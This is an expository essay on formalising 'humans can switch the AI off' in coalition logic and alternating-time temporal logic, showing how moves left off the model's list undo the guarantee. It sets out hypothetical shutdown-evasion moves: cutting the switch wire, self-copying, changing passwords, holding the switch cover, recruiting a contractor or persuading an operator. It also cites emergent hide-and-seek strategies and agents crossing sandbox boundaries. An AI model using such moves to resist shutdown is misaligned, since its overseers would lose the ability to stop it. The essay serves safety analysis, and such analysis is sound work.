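# Modelling an AI's open-ended actions in concurrent game structures

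## Concurrent game structures and what humans can enforce

Coalition logic and alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) are formal languages for stating what a group of agents can bring about whatever the other agents do. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) sets out ATL in full, five years after a first conference version, and *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (Pauly, 1999) proposes an early form of coalition logic. The worked examples in this literature include railway crossings, shared memory and voting procedures, but the same notation can express the claim that the humans can switch the AI off whatever the AI does.

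A proof of that sentence establishes less than it seems to, because it is only about a model of the situation. The model lists, for each state of affairs, the options open to the humans and the options open to the AI. The proof shows that in this model the humans always have an option that ends with the AI off, whichever of its listed options the AI takes. It doesn't predict that anybody will press the switch, and it doesn't depend on what the AI wants. How far we can rely on such a proof depends on how the model works.

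### Systems that face an environment

Temporal logics describe how a system changes over time, and engineers use programs called model checkers to test whether a design has a property written in such a logic. The logics that came before ATL suit what Alur and colleagues call closed systems, whose behaviour depends only on their own state. Engineers can ask whether a property holds in every possible run of a closed system, or in at least one. An open system interacts with an environment that it does not control, and what happens next depends on both. Engineers can therefore also ask whether the system can make choices that guarantee the property whatever the environment chooses.

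Their example is a protocol that coordinates several processors sharing a memory. The designers wanted to ensure that no processor could permanently lose access to a memory cell. The older logic CTL could express only that there is always some continuation in which processor *a* gets to read and write. That can be true even if *a* needs every other processor to cooperate. The ATL version is stronger because it requires that *a* can get access no matter what the others do.

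An off switch calls for the stronger kind of statement because people want to be able to choose whether the AI ends up off. It isn't enough that the AI ends up off in some course of events, since this is true even of an AI that goes off only when it cooperates. Requiring it to end up off in every course of events would also be wrong, since people will often want to leave it on.

### The pieces of the structure

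ATL formulas are true or false in a concurrent game structure, a model in which all agents choose at the same time and their joint choice fixes the next state. Alur and colleagues define it as a tuple ⟨k, Q, Π, π, d, δ⟩, with these parts:

- a number k ≥ 1 of agents (they call them players);
- a finite set Q of states;
- a finite set Π of propositions, and a labelling π that fixes which of them are true in each state;
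- for each agent a and each state q, a number d<sub>a</sub>(q) ≥ 1 of moves;
- a transition function δ, which takes a state and one move from each agent and returns the next state.

The moves of agent a in state q are the numbers from 1 to d<sub>a</sub>(q), and a number's only meaning is how δ uses it to determine the next state. If d<sub>a</sub>(q) is 2, the agent has exactly two options in that state, and a proof about the model covers only those two.

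Take a small structure with two agents, the humans H (one agent, for simplicity) and the AI. It has three states. In *run* the AI is running and the switch works. In *off* the AI is off. In *locked* the AI is running and the switch is dead. In state *run* the humans can press or wait, and the AI can work or idle. That makes four joint choices, and the transition function sends them to these next states:

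| In state *run* | AI works | AI idles |
|---|---|---|
| Humans press | *off* | *off* |
| Humans wait | *run* | *run* |

The other two states lead back to themselves whatever anyone chooses. (Each agent must have at least one move everywhere, so one can give both of them a single move there, "do nothing".)

### Some human choice, then every AI move

The basic formula of coalition logic is [H]p, which means that the coalition H can enforce p in the next state. It is true in a state q when the members of H can choose moves such that, whatever moves the other agents choose, the transition function leads to a state where p holds. Pauly (2001) describes this condition in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures* as the coalition having a joint strategy that results in the desired outcome "no matter what strategies the other players choose".

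In the table, [H]off means that some row contains only *off*. The row for pressing contains only *off*, so [H]off holds in *run*. [H]run also holds there, because the row for waiting contains only *run*. The AI's choice between working and idling does not affect the next state. Pauly calls a game a dictatorship if one agent can settle the outcome alone, whichever outcome it prefers. In *run* the humans are the dictator, which is desirable.

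The order of the quantifiers matters, and it is easy to get wrong. Suppose that the AI draws its power from one of two lines, and that at each step it picks a line while the humans cut one:

| Two power lines | AI uses line 1 | AI uses line 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cut line 1 | *off* | *run* |
| Humans cut line 2 | *run* | *off* |

For every AI move there is a human move that switches it off. Yet [H]off is false here, because the humans must choose without seeing the AI's move, and no single row contains only *off*. The AI cannot enforce *run* either, since neither column contains only *run*. Alur and colleagues use an abstract structure of the same shape to show that one agent may be unable to enforce p even though the other cannot avoid p. This is possible because the agents choose simultaneously. If they take turns, so that only one of them has a real choice in any state, then either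 one side can enforce the outcome or the other side can avoid it.

Alur and colleagues describe evaluating a formula as a game between a protagonist, who chooses for H, and an antagonist, who chooses for everyone else. In each round the protagonist chooses first, and the antagonist responds knowing that choice. A proof of [H]off therefore holds even against an AI that predicts the humans perfectly.

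Another of their examples shows that predicting the other side's choice can change what a player can enforce without changing what can happen. One process controls a variable x and the environment controls a variable y. In the first version, the environment has two moves in every state, which set y to true or to false. The second version adds two moves, which give y the value that x is about to take or the opposite value. The same sequences of states are possible in both versions, but the environment can guarantee that x and y are equal only in the second. Working out what each side can enforce therefore requires knowing the available moves as well as the possible sequences of states.

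If the AI with two power lines gains a comparable extra move, "use whichever line the humans leave alone", it can enforce staying on, which it could not do before. But an extra move of this kind can never make a true [H]off false. Once the humans' choice is fixed, reacting to it amounts to making one of the moves the AI already had, and the proof covers all of those. Anticipation alone therefore does not threaten this sort of guarantee, and only a move with a result that is not in the table could.

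### From one step to a strategy

ATL extends this to goals that take time. An agent's strategy assigns a move to every finite sequence of states that the system may have gone through so far. The formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ψ is true in a state when the members of H have strategies such that every infinite run from that state in which they follow those strategies satisfies the temporal goal ψ. The goal can be that something holds in the next state (○), always (□), eventually (◇), or until something else does (U). Coalition logic's [H]p is the one-step case, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩○p.

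With these pieces one can write down "humans can always switch the AI off" properly. Let the proposition *running* be true in both *run* and *locked*. The formula is

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□(running → ⟨⟨H⟩⟩○off)

The empty coalition ∅ has no strategy to follow, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□ covers every state that the system can reach by any moves. The formula means that in all of those states, if the AI is running, the humans can enforce *off* in the next step. It is true in state *run*, even though the structure contains a state, *locked*, in which the AI is running and the humans can do nothing about it. The formula is true only because none of the listed moves leads from *run* to *locked*, and it would become false if someone added an AI move that did.

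Alur and colleagues have a formula with the same shape in their railway example, where a train and a gate controller share a crossing. It says that whenever the train is in the gate, the controller has a move that gets it out one step later. This holds in all four states of their model because, when the train is in the gate, the train has only one move and the controller can either keep the gate closed or reopen it to new requests. If the controller reopens it, the train is outside in the next state. The model does not include a train that breaks down on the crossing. That is reasonable in an illustration of a protocol, but as evidence about real trains, the result would be only as good as the assumption that they do not stall.

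The check is mechanical and uses an operation that Alur and colleagues call Pre. Given a coalition and a set of target states, Pre returns the states from which the coalition can force the next state into the target. To find where the humans can eventually get the AI off, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩◇off, the procedure starts with the set {*off*}. Pre gives {*off*, *run*}, since pressing in *run* turns the AI off. Applying Pre again adds nothing, because no human move leads out of *locked*, so the procedure stops. The formula is true in *off* and *run* and false in *locked*. The humans' strategy is to press when in *run*, which requires no memory. Memoryless strategies are enough for every ATL goal of this kind.

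Model checking time grows only linearly with the size of the structure and the length of the formula, but the number of states typically grows exponentially with the size of the system's description. This form of ATL also assumes that every agent knows which state the system is in. Alur and colleagues treat partial information separately and show that it makes model checking undecidable in general.

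### What "whatever the AI does" ranges over

Alur and colleagues give each agent a finite number of moves in each state, but this limit is not, in general, the source of the difficulty in modelling a capable AI. Pauly's *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002) attaches a strategic game to every state. The set of agents must be finite, but each agent's set of actions need only be non-empty, so it may be infinite. A modeller could give the AI one move for every text it might ever output, and [H]p would keep the same meaning.

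Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini found in *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions* that Pauly's theorem about which patterns of coalitional power can arise from a game fails for some games with infinitely many states. They also showed that correcting the theorem does not change the axioms of coalition logic. The problem does not arise for a finite model such as a three-state switch.

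The list of moves is closed, whether it is finite or infinite, so "for every AI move" means every move on the list. The guarantee can look stronger than that because it rests on few other assumptions about the AI. Pauly leaves preferences out of his games to study what groups can achieve independently of what they would like to achieve. A proof of [H]off therefore needs no premise about the AI's goals, honesty or training, and it covers hostile and helpful AIs alike. All the assumptions about the AI are in the moves and the transition function.

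The moves on the list are also meant to be those the agent can make, whether or not it is permitted to make them. Li and Ju (2024) state in *A minimal coalition logic* that an action can be available to an agent who does not know about it, does not want to perform it, or would break the law by performing it. By that standard, a modeller cannot leave a move off the AI's list because its developers have forbidden it. Li and Ju also remark that formulas of coalition logic do not refer to unavailable actions, so how a model treats them makes no technical difference.

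They mainly object to three other assumptions in the usual models, which they consider too strong. The first is that every coalition always has an available action. The second is that agents choose independently, so any available choice by one group can be combined with any available choice by the rest. The third is that a complete set of choices has exactly one outcome. The switch example relies on all three. Because choices are independent, the AI cannot remove the humans' option to press by acting in the same step, though in another model the AI's move could change what pressing leads to. Because each complete set of choices has only one outcome, the switch never fails by chance. To represent a faulty contact, one would have to add another agent, the wiring, with a move for failing, and [H]off would then be false.

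Li and Ju build a weaker logic whose models need none of the three. Even those models start from a set of actions and a function that specifies which actions are available in each state.

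## How one unlisted AI move undoes a guarantee

Suppose that the AI in the switch example can also cut the wire behind the switch, and that it is fast enough to do so even when somebody presses at the same moment. Call this move "disable". It leads to *locked*, where the AI is running and the switch is dead, whatever the humans choose:

| In state *run* | AI works | AI idles | AI disables |
|---|---|---|---|
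| Humans press | *off* | *off* | *locked* |
| Humans wait | *run* | *run* | *locked* |

No row contains only *off* any more, so [H]off is now false in *run*. The AI can also now force *locked*, because its new column contains only that state. [H](off or locked) remains true because the humans can still press, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI ends up off.

The formulas about longer stretches of time fail too. The search for states from which the humans can eventually turn the AI off starts with {*off*}. Pre now adds no states to this set, because neither human choice in *run* guarantees a move to *off*. So ⟨⟨H⟩⟩◇off is true only in *off*.

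The damage is less obvious if the AI is slower. Suppose that cutting the wire takes a full step and that a press during that step still works. The new move then leads to *off* if the humans press and to *locked* if they wait. [H]off remains true in *run*, because the row for pressing still contains only *off*. But the standing guarantee, that the humans can enforce *off* in the next step whenever the AI is running, is now false. If they wait while the AI cuts the wire, the system moves to *locked*, where the AI is still running and they can no longer do this.

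### Extra AI moves never help the humans

Giving the AI more moves can remove a human guarantee of the form [H]p, where p is a proposition, but cannot create one. Let M and M⁺ be structures that are alike except that M⁺ gives the AI extra moves in some states, and perhaps some new states for those moves to lead to. Suppose that [H]p is true in M⁺ at a state q that M also contains. Then the humans have a choice c at q that leads to a p-state whatever the AI does in M⁺. Every AI move available at q in M is also available there in M⁺, so c leads to a p-state for those moves too, and [H]p is true at q in M.

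So if the humans can enforce something when the AI has the extra moves, they can also enforce it when the AI doesn't. Adding AI moves can make [H]p false but never make it true. The same argument works for strategies over time. If the humans follow a fixed strategy, every run that is possible in M is also possible in M⁺, so if all the runs in M⁺ satisfy a goal, all the runs in M do too. This is why some modellers deliberately give the AI more moves than it really has.

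The result holds even when the added move is helpful. If the AI could repair the switch in *locked*, the humans still couldn't enforce a return to *run*, since the AI need not make the repair. The added move instead enlarges the set of outcomes that the AI can enforce, alone or together with the humans. Unlisted moves can therefore falsify a claim that the AI *cannot* enforce something, just as they can falsify a claim that the humans can.

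A guarantee [H]p survives new AI moves if at least one human choice that used to work still leads to p against all of them. In the switch example, only pressing the switch worked, so one move that defeated it was enough to break the guarantee. Humans with two separate switches might keep [H]off after losing one of them. But an AI with one unlisted move against each switch could still break the guarantee, even if no single move defeats both.

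### Three ways to read the proof

The original proof is still correct. The sentence "the humans can switch the AI off whatever it does" can mean three things, and the unlisted move affects each differently.

Read as a theorem, the sentence is about a mathematical structure in which the human has two choices and the AI has two moves in *run*. [H]off is true there. Adding "disable" gives a different structure, and nothing an AI does in the world changes a fact about either one.

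Read as a conditional about the world, the guarantee means that if the model is right, and in particular if everything the AI can do matches a listed move, then the humans can switch the AI off. The condition is false for an AI that can cut the wire, because that move isn't listed. Logicians count an "if" sentence with a false condition as true, so the conditional is still true, but it doesn't show whether the humans can switch this AI off. A guarantee that is true only because its condition is false is called *vacuous*.

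Without its condition, the sentence is false of an AI that can cut the wire, but it can be true of another AI by luck. Suppose that an AI's only unlisted move is to crash its own server, which leaves it off whether or not anybody presses the button. The list of moves is then incomplete, so the conditional is vacuous. The humans can still switch this AI off whatever it does, but the proof doesn't establish this because it didn't cover the crash.

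| | The list is complete | Unlisted move: crash | Unlisted move: disable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem about the model | true | true | true |
| Conditional about the world | true and informative | true but vacuous | true but vacuous |
| Plain claim about the world | true, as the proof shows | true by luck | false |

The condition concerns what the AI *can* do, which may differ from what it does. An AI that can cut the wire but never does will switch off every time somebody presses the button, so its test record will look the same as that of an AI that can't cut it.

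One could fall back on the weaker claim that pressing will turn the AI off if the AI makes a listed move on this occasion. This is informative whenever the AI keeps to the list. But it doesn't cover every move the AI might make, and [H]off was appealing because it needed no premise about how the AI would choose.

### The number of moves is not the difficulty

The number of actions available to an AI has very little effect on what the humans can enforce, even when the AI writes text and so has more possible outputs than anybody could list.

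In a given state, an AI move affects the truth of a formula only through the next state it produces against each human choice. Two moves that produce the same next state against every human choice are interchangeable, so deleting one does not change what any coalition can enforce. In the original switch example, working and idling are interchangeable in *run*, so the AI has only one distinct move there. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) makes the more general point that, for many strategic logics, the names of a model's moves and the details of which moves are available do not matter as long as the resulting powers are the same.

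If there are n states and m human choices, a move assigns one of the n next states to each choice, so there are at most n<sup>m</sup> different moves. With three states and two choices, this gives nine. The table shows how adding each of the nine to the original example affects the two guarantees in *run*. "Both" means that [H]off and the standing guarantee both still hold.

| Next state if the humans press | *off* if they wait | *run* if they wait | *locked* if they wait |
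|---|---|---|---|
| *off* | both | both (work, idle) | [H]off only (slow cut) |
| *run* | neither | neither | neither |
| *locked* | neither | neither | neither (disable) |

Even an AI with infinitely many moves has, in effect, one of the 511 non-empty selections from these nine. The bound grows quickly because m counts the joint choices of all the humans, and ten people with two options each have 1,024. It is still finite, though, and most of what an AI could write or compute presumably falls into the same cell as working and idling.

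The AI's moves should be grouped together only if they have the same result *against each human choice*. *Seven kinds of equivalent models for generalized coalition logics* (Chen and Ju, 2025) uses a coarser grouping, which puts a coalition's moves together if they have the same set of possible outcomes. That is enough to determine what the coalition can enforce by itself, but it would give wrong answers about what its opponents can enforce. In the example with two power lines, the AI's two moves have the same possible outcomes, *off* and *run*. The humans can enforce *off* by cutting line 1 if the AI has only that line, but they can't enforce it if the AI has both.

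A single AI move in any of the bottom six cells makes [H]off false, no matter how many moves fall in the safe cells. So the difficulty is knowing which cells the AI's real options fall into and whether the table has the right states.

### Infinitely many states

This counting argument needs a finite set of states. With infinitely many states, interchangeable moves can still be treated as one, but there may be infinitely many distinct moves, too many to check one by one.

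A modeller might then give up on moves and state directly which sets of outcomes each coalition can enforce. Pauly proposed five conditions, together called playability, that such a specification should meet:

- a coalition that can enforce a set of outcomes can enforce any larger set;
- no coalition can enforce the empty set;
- every coalition can enforce the set of all outcomes;
- separate coalitions can combine their powers;
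- all the agents together can enforce any set of outcomes that isn't ruled out in advance.

Goranko and colleagues show that these conditions are not sufficient. Their counterexample has a single agent, and its states are the natural numbers. The agent can enforce any infinite set of numbers. The empty coalition, whose powers represent what will happen whatever anybody does, can enforce any set that leaves out only finitely many numbers. These powers meet all five conditions. But they rule out each particular number as the next state, even though the next state must be some number.

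No list of moves, even an infinite one, could produce these powers. In a real game, the outcomes that can occur form the smallest set that the empty coalition can enforce. Here there is no smallest set, because any set it can enforce stays enforceable when one more number is removed. Goranko and colleagues call a specification truly playable if it corresponds to a game. If the set of states is finite, every playable specification is truly playable, because the overlap of all the sets that the empty coalition can enforce is then the smallest such set.

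The practical risk is limited to models with infinitely many states, where a modeller could rule out an AI's possible results one at a time, satisfy all five conditions, and still end up with a specification that no AI could fit. Coalition logic cannot express the difference between playable and truly playable specifications, so Goranko and colleagues extend its language to do so.

### Four things an unlisted move can do

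"Disable" is the easiest kind of unlisted move for the modeller to handle, because it only adds a new way to reach a state the model already lists. Once somebody has thought of the move, the modeller can fix the model by adding a column to the table.

An unlisted move can also reach a state that the model lacks. Suppose the AI copies itself to another machine just before the humans press. The original stops but the copy runs, which is not described by *run*, *off* or *locked*. The modeller must add a state and decide whether the proposition *off* is true in it. If *off* means the original program has stopped, [H]off may remain true, but it is no longer the guarantee anybody wanted. If *off* means no copy is running, [H]off is false. Even the statement that the next state will be *run*, *off* or *locked*, which was trivially true in the old model, no longer holds. With a fourth state, the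 number of distinct AI moves rises from 9 to 16.

Other AI moves take options away from the humans. If the loss comes later, as when an AI changes the passwords overnight, an ordinary structure can represent the result as a state in which the humans have fewer useful moves. A loss within the same step is harder to represent. If the switch has a cover that the AI can hold shut, nobody can press the switch while the AI is holding the cover, but an ordinary structure allows every human move to occur together with every AI move.

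Finally, the AI can bring in new agents by starting a second AI, hiring a contractor or persuading one of the operators. An ordinary structure has the same agents in every state, but a modeller who foresees the contractor can include him from the start, with nothing to do until the AI hires him. A contractor who sides with the AI affects the truth of [H]off in the same way as extra AI moves, because the humans' choice has to work against everything the others might do together. A persuaded operator does more damage because H loses a member, and a coalition can never enforce more than a larger one that contains it. Li and Ju keep this principle as an axiom even in their weakest logic.

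### What ordinary models cannot express

Li and Ju's criticism of seriality, independence and determinism helps to separate the moves a modeller forgot from those an ordinary structure cannot represent. *Completeness of coalition logics with seriality, independence of agents, or determinism* (Li and Ju, 2024) defines a broader class of models, general concurrent game frames. Such a frame has a set of states, a finite set of agents, a set of moves, and a function that takes a state and one move from each agent and returns a *set* of next states. If that set is empty, those moves cannot occur together in that state. A coalition's choice is available if the other agents have at least one combination of moves that can occur with it, and its possible outcomes are all the next states that such combinations can produce with it.

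The three assumptions are then properties that a frame may have or lack. Seriality means that every coalition always has an available choice, independence means that available choices of separate coalitions can always be combined, and determinism means that each available joint choice has one outcome.

Holding the cover shut violates independence. Li and Ju's example is a room with one chair and two people, either of whom can sit, but not both at once. The obvious way to fit such cases into an ordinary model is to replace "press" with "try to press", since people can always try. Li and Ju object that every joint choice would then count as available, which makes availability trivial, and that the result of two people trying to take the same chair doesn't seem determined. The replacement works well enough for an off switch, though. Trying to press while the AI holds the cover leads to *run*,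 so [H]off is false, as it should be.

The answer is different in a general frame. Pressing and holding have no joint outcome, so pressing has possible outcomes only when the AI does something else, and all of those lead to *off*. [H]off is therefore true by Li and Ju's definition, even though the AI can prevent anybody from pressing. The AI can also hold the cover to enforce that it keeps running. In ordinary coalition logic this would contradict [H]off, because the humans and the AI could combine their choices and enforce that the AI is both off and running. In the weaker logic, [H]off means only that the humans have a choice that is available under some conditions and that ensures *off* if they make it.

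The earlier proof that extra AI moves never help the humans also depends on independence. Suppose the cover stays shut unless the AI releases it during the same step, and the AI at first has no move for releasing it. Pressing is not available, and [H]off is false. Adding the move "release" makes pressing available. Its only possible outcome is *off*, so [H]off becomes true, although the AI need never release the cover. A modeller can restore the proof by requiring a human choice that can occur together with every available AI move.

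Li and Ju consider whether ordinary coalition logic could simulate models that lack the three assumptions. They suggest handling seriality with a label that marks states where the game is over, and determinism with an extra agent that stands for the environment. They find no natural method for independence. They tentatively conclude that simulation may be possible in all three cases but would not be trivial. Ordinary models therefore handle the same-step removal of a human option worst of the four kinds of unlisted move.

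Even with seriality dropped, a general frame cannot describe a state in which the AI acts and the humans have no move at all. Wang and Dou (2026), in *The Lattice of Coalition Logics Between MCL and CL*, derive from the axioms of the weakest logic that if any coalition has an available choice in a state, every coalition has one. The humans must therefore have at least the move "do nothing", just as in an ordinary model. A general frame can describe a dead end, where no agent has a move. There [H]off is false, but "every next state is *off*" is true because there are no next states, so a guarantee written in that form would again be vacuously true.

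Li and Ju point out that modellers often include only some of the agents, because they don't know who else is acting or don't think the others matter. Leaving out an agent can make a model non-deterministic, because that agent's effects then look like chance. For example, the humans press and the AI works on both Monday and Tuesday, but the result is *off* on Monday and *run* on Tuesday because the contractor had bridged the switch by then. Adding an environment agent makes the model formally deterministic again. Li and Ju, following an example from Sergot, find this strained in some cases. If two people throw a vase out of a window and it breaks, it seems strange to say that nature also acted. That objection matters little for a guarantee, which has to hold for every possible result however the model accounts for it.

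### Recent results on the weaker models

Keeping or dropping each of the three assumptions gives eight logics. Li and Ju proved in 2024 that each has a complete set of axioms. Chen and Ju then showed that, for each logic, six other kinds of model determine the same valid formulas. Three of these have no moves and only specify, for each coalition, the sets of outcomes its choices allow.

Wang and Dou study the logics that lie between the weakest of the eight and ordinary coalition logic. Among the maximal ones, they find infinitely many in which independence fails and infinitely many in which determinism fails, but only one in which seriality fails. They also show that for some pairs of the eight logics, no set of axioms limited to a fixed number of steps ahead can capture what the two have in common. The proof uses games with two defects separated by an arbitrarily long stretch of ordinary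 play.

Chen and colleagues use a more detailed notion of power. The usual kind, which they call an alpha power, is a set of outcomes to which a coalition can limit the result. An actual power is the exact set of outcomes that one of the coalition's choices leaves open. In their example, robot *a* controls a warehouse gate and can open it, close it or leave the decision to robot *b*. If a fault makes the gate close whenever *a* delegates, every coalition can still guarantee the same things as before, but *a* has lost the option that left both results open. In the switch example, actual powers show directly what "disable" does. Before the change, pressing left only *off* open and waiting left only *run*. After it, each also leaves *locked* open.

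Their main theorems identify which systems of powers can arise in a game with exactly two agents. They cover both notions of power and all eight combinations of assumptions, so they apply when the humans are modelled as a single agent facing one AI. With three agents, the conditions for actual powers are no longer sufficient, because the powers of overlapping coalitions must also fit together in a single game. Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026), in *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames*, extend the results to any finite number of agents for the four classes of frame that do not assume independence. For frames that do assume it, they characterise actual powers only by adding abstract labels that stand for joint choices. A characterisation in terms of the powers alone is still missing, so if an AI brings in a third agent, the theory covers the resulting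 case only partly.

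## The view that an advanced AI's options cannot be listed

Some writers on AI safety argue that no list of moves can be complete for a sufficiently capable AI acting in the real world, even if the modeller adds a column, as for "disable", whenever a new move comes to mind.

### Cognitive uncontainability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* when we can't hold all of its possible strategies in our minds. The article *Cognitive uncontainability*, on the website Arbital, illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play at least as well by making them, so people who play worse than Deep Blue can't predict all of its moves. An AI can also be uncontainable without being smarter than us, if it searches a part of the strategy space that people handle badly.

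The rules of chess fix every legal move, so a proof can cover all of Deep Blue's options even if no one can predict which one it will choose. Unpredictability undermines the proof's guarantee only if the AI has options that the modeller's rules leave out.

Yudkowsky's stronger idea covers such options. An agent is *strongly* uncontainable when it knows facts we don't and can use them in strategies that we wouldn't recognise as successful even if we saw them in advance. His example is a person in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. This person would understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. A modeller in that position could list every move the AI has and still get the table wrong, by entering the air conditioner as a move that does nothing.

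The argument depends on the domain being *rich*. In Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a problem is rich if more computing power keeps yielding improvements on the best solution so far. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because people can explore it completely. A problem also isn't rich if its only good solution is out of reach and all the others are equally bad, because more search then gains nothing. Rich domains are also more likely to have rules we don't know, and Yudkowsky counts human psychology as a rich domain.

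A person who knows the basic strategies can always draw at tic-tac-toe, even against a perfect player. But a computer that plays tic-tac-toe is also a physical object in a world with people in it. Yudkowsky imagines it switching its transistors so that they act as a radio, getting onto the internet, and offering a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. These actions are outside the rules of tic-tac-toe, which allow at most nine moves. Whether the domain is rich therefore depends on whether we mean the game on paper or a game against a real person. An off switch is always part of the physical world, as in the second case.

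### An agent that is part of its environment

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, gives a more general reason to expect missing moves. It contrasts Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who is acting in the real world. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. Emmy is inside the environment she is trying to change and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else in it. The survey calls agents like Alexei *dualistic* and points out that our best theories of rational agency mostly assume that agents are dualistic. Agents like Emmy don't have well-defined input and output channels.

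A concurrent game structure treats the AI like Alexei, the video-game player in "Embedded Agency", because the AI affects the next state only through its move. The structure doesn't represent the hardware that produces the move, so it omits any effect of the hardware unless the modeller includes it as a move. A real computer gives off heat and radio waves, draws varying amounts of power, and takes a varying time to answer, which an operator may notice. Any of these could in principle carry a signal.

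Emmy is also smaller than her environment, so she can't store an accurate and detailed model of it. The survey concludes that the true universe is not among the hypotheses she considers. Human modellers can likewise weigh all their hypotheses carefully and still have left out the true one.

It is even unclear what it means for an embedded agent to have several moves. The agent takes only one action, and which one it takes is a fact about the environment. Similarly, a program with fixed inputs and no random element will do one particular thing. A modeller can deal with this by listing as moves everything the AI might do, as far as the modeller can tell. The list then gets longer when the modeller is less certain what the AI will do, as it should. But it omits any move the modeller never thought of, and nothing on the list shows that the move is missing.

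### The hide-and-seek experiment

In one experiment, designers missed options in a world they had built themselves. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps and randomly generated walls. A game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers couldn't move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. No agent got points for touching a box or a ramp.

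The agents had three types of action, which they could combine in a single step. They could move by applying a force or a turn to themselves, grab the closest object in front of them, or lock an object in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The agents learned by playing against each other, and their strategies developed in six phases. The number of games for the last phase comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the numbers for the other phases come from Baker and colleagues.

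| Phase | New strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | from the start |
| 2 | Hiders build forts from boxes and walls and lock them | about 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to jump into the forts | about 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge and lock them | about 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride on top of boxes ("box surfing") | about 380 million |
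| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building a fort | about 458 million |

Baker and colleagues thought the fourth phase would be the last, since locking the ramps seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. Then the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the fort. This works because an agent can apply a force to itself even when it is not on the ground, and if it is gripping the box beneath it, the box moves too. OpenAI wrote in its post about the project that the agents had found some strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

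In a variant of the game, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, during the preparation phase, while the seekers couldn't move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and trapped them there with long boxes. An AI that changes the passwords before anybody tries to use the switch would be doing much the same thing.

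The list of elementary actions was complete, because box surfing consists only of moving and grabbing. The designers had overlooked what those actions led to in certain states, which in a concurrent game structure is part of the transition function. A model that used the simulator's code as its transition function would have included box surfing, but it would have had far too many states to check exhaustively. A small model with moves like "chase" and "use a ramp" would have left it out. People who want a model they can check usually have to write a small one like this, so the experiment does support the view that lists of such moves are unreliable.

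It also shows why watching an AI is a poor way to complete the list. The agents played about 270 million more games after the fourth phase before they started surfing. In other training runs, Baker and colleagues used smaller batches of experience, and the agents never reached the fourth phase. When they removed the walls and fixed the starting positions, only two phases appeared. Anyone who had watched only those runs would have made a shorter list and had no sign that it was incomplete.

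These agents were not advanced, and Baker told Quanta Magazine that he thought they were very far from anything we would consider intelligent. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist outside the project, doubted that the result was surprising after earlier work on the video games Dota and StarCraft. If he is right and such surprises are routine, there is even less reason to trust that a list of an AI's options is complete.

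### Agents that write their own actions

The hide-and-seek agents had a fixed set of elementary actions, but many newer agents act by writing and running code. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) proposed an early version of this, in which a language model writes Python code, runs it in an interpreter, and adjusts it based on the results. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes a wider shift from predefined function calls to executable programs and direct control of ordinary computer interfaces. It gives restricted scope, and the resulting safety, as the main advantage of predefined calls.

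Formal descriptions of these agents can still contain a short list of tools. *SkillShield* (2026) models a coding agent as a language model, a system prompt and a finite set of tools. But the agent's actions include shell commands, so a single tool can let it do anything the command line allows. The tools may also change while the agent is working. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) presents an agent that starts with only bash, a standard command line, and rewrites the software around its own model as it solves a problem. The word "bash" would be a complete list of its initial options, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it about what the agent can bring about.

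In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), the agent controls a robot arm. Each formal action is a program that the agent writes and runs on the robot, and the next state is the physical result. The set of all programs is infinite but easy to define exactly. The transition function is again the hard part, since it now has to include how everything within the arm's reach behaves. The paper describes safety in terms of a set of unsafe outcomes, so nobody has to list the programs that could cause them.

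Developers try to limit what such agents can do. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) distinguishes permission rules, which set out what a coding agent should do, from an operating-system sandbox, which limits what it can do. A forbidden move stays on the agent's list of options if the agent can break the rule, whereas a working sandbox removes moves from the list. But no sandbox contains a physical action, and software sandboxes can also fail. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) cites OpenAI agents that crossed isolation boundaries during an evaluation in July 2026.

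### Players who are unaware of a move

Economists and computer scientists have developed formal models of people who have never thought of a possibility. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, distinguishes being unaware of an event, which means not having it in mind at all, from being uncertain about it, which means being able to conceive of it but not knowing whether it is the case. In one example, an investor is sure that a firm is profitable, partly because they have never thought of a sophisticated kind of fraud that the usual checks would miss.

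In Holliday's model, an agent is aware of an event exactly when it is aware of the event's negation. So a modeller who has never thought of using transistors as a radio can't write down the specific assumption that the AI won't use them that way.

Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, apply unawareness to games. In their first example, player A can go down, which ends the game with a payoff of 1 for each player, or across, which lets player B choose. If B then goes down, A gets 2 and B gets 3. If B goes across, A gets 0 and B gets 2. If A knows all this, A goes across, expecting B to go down. But if A is unaware that B can go down, A's list of B's moves is incomplete, so A expects to get 0 by going across and goes down instead, which leaves both players worse off.

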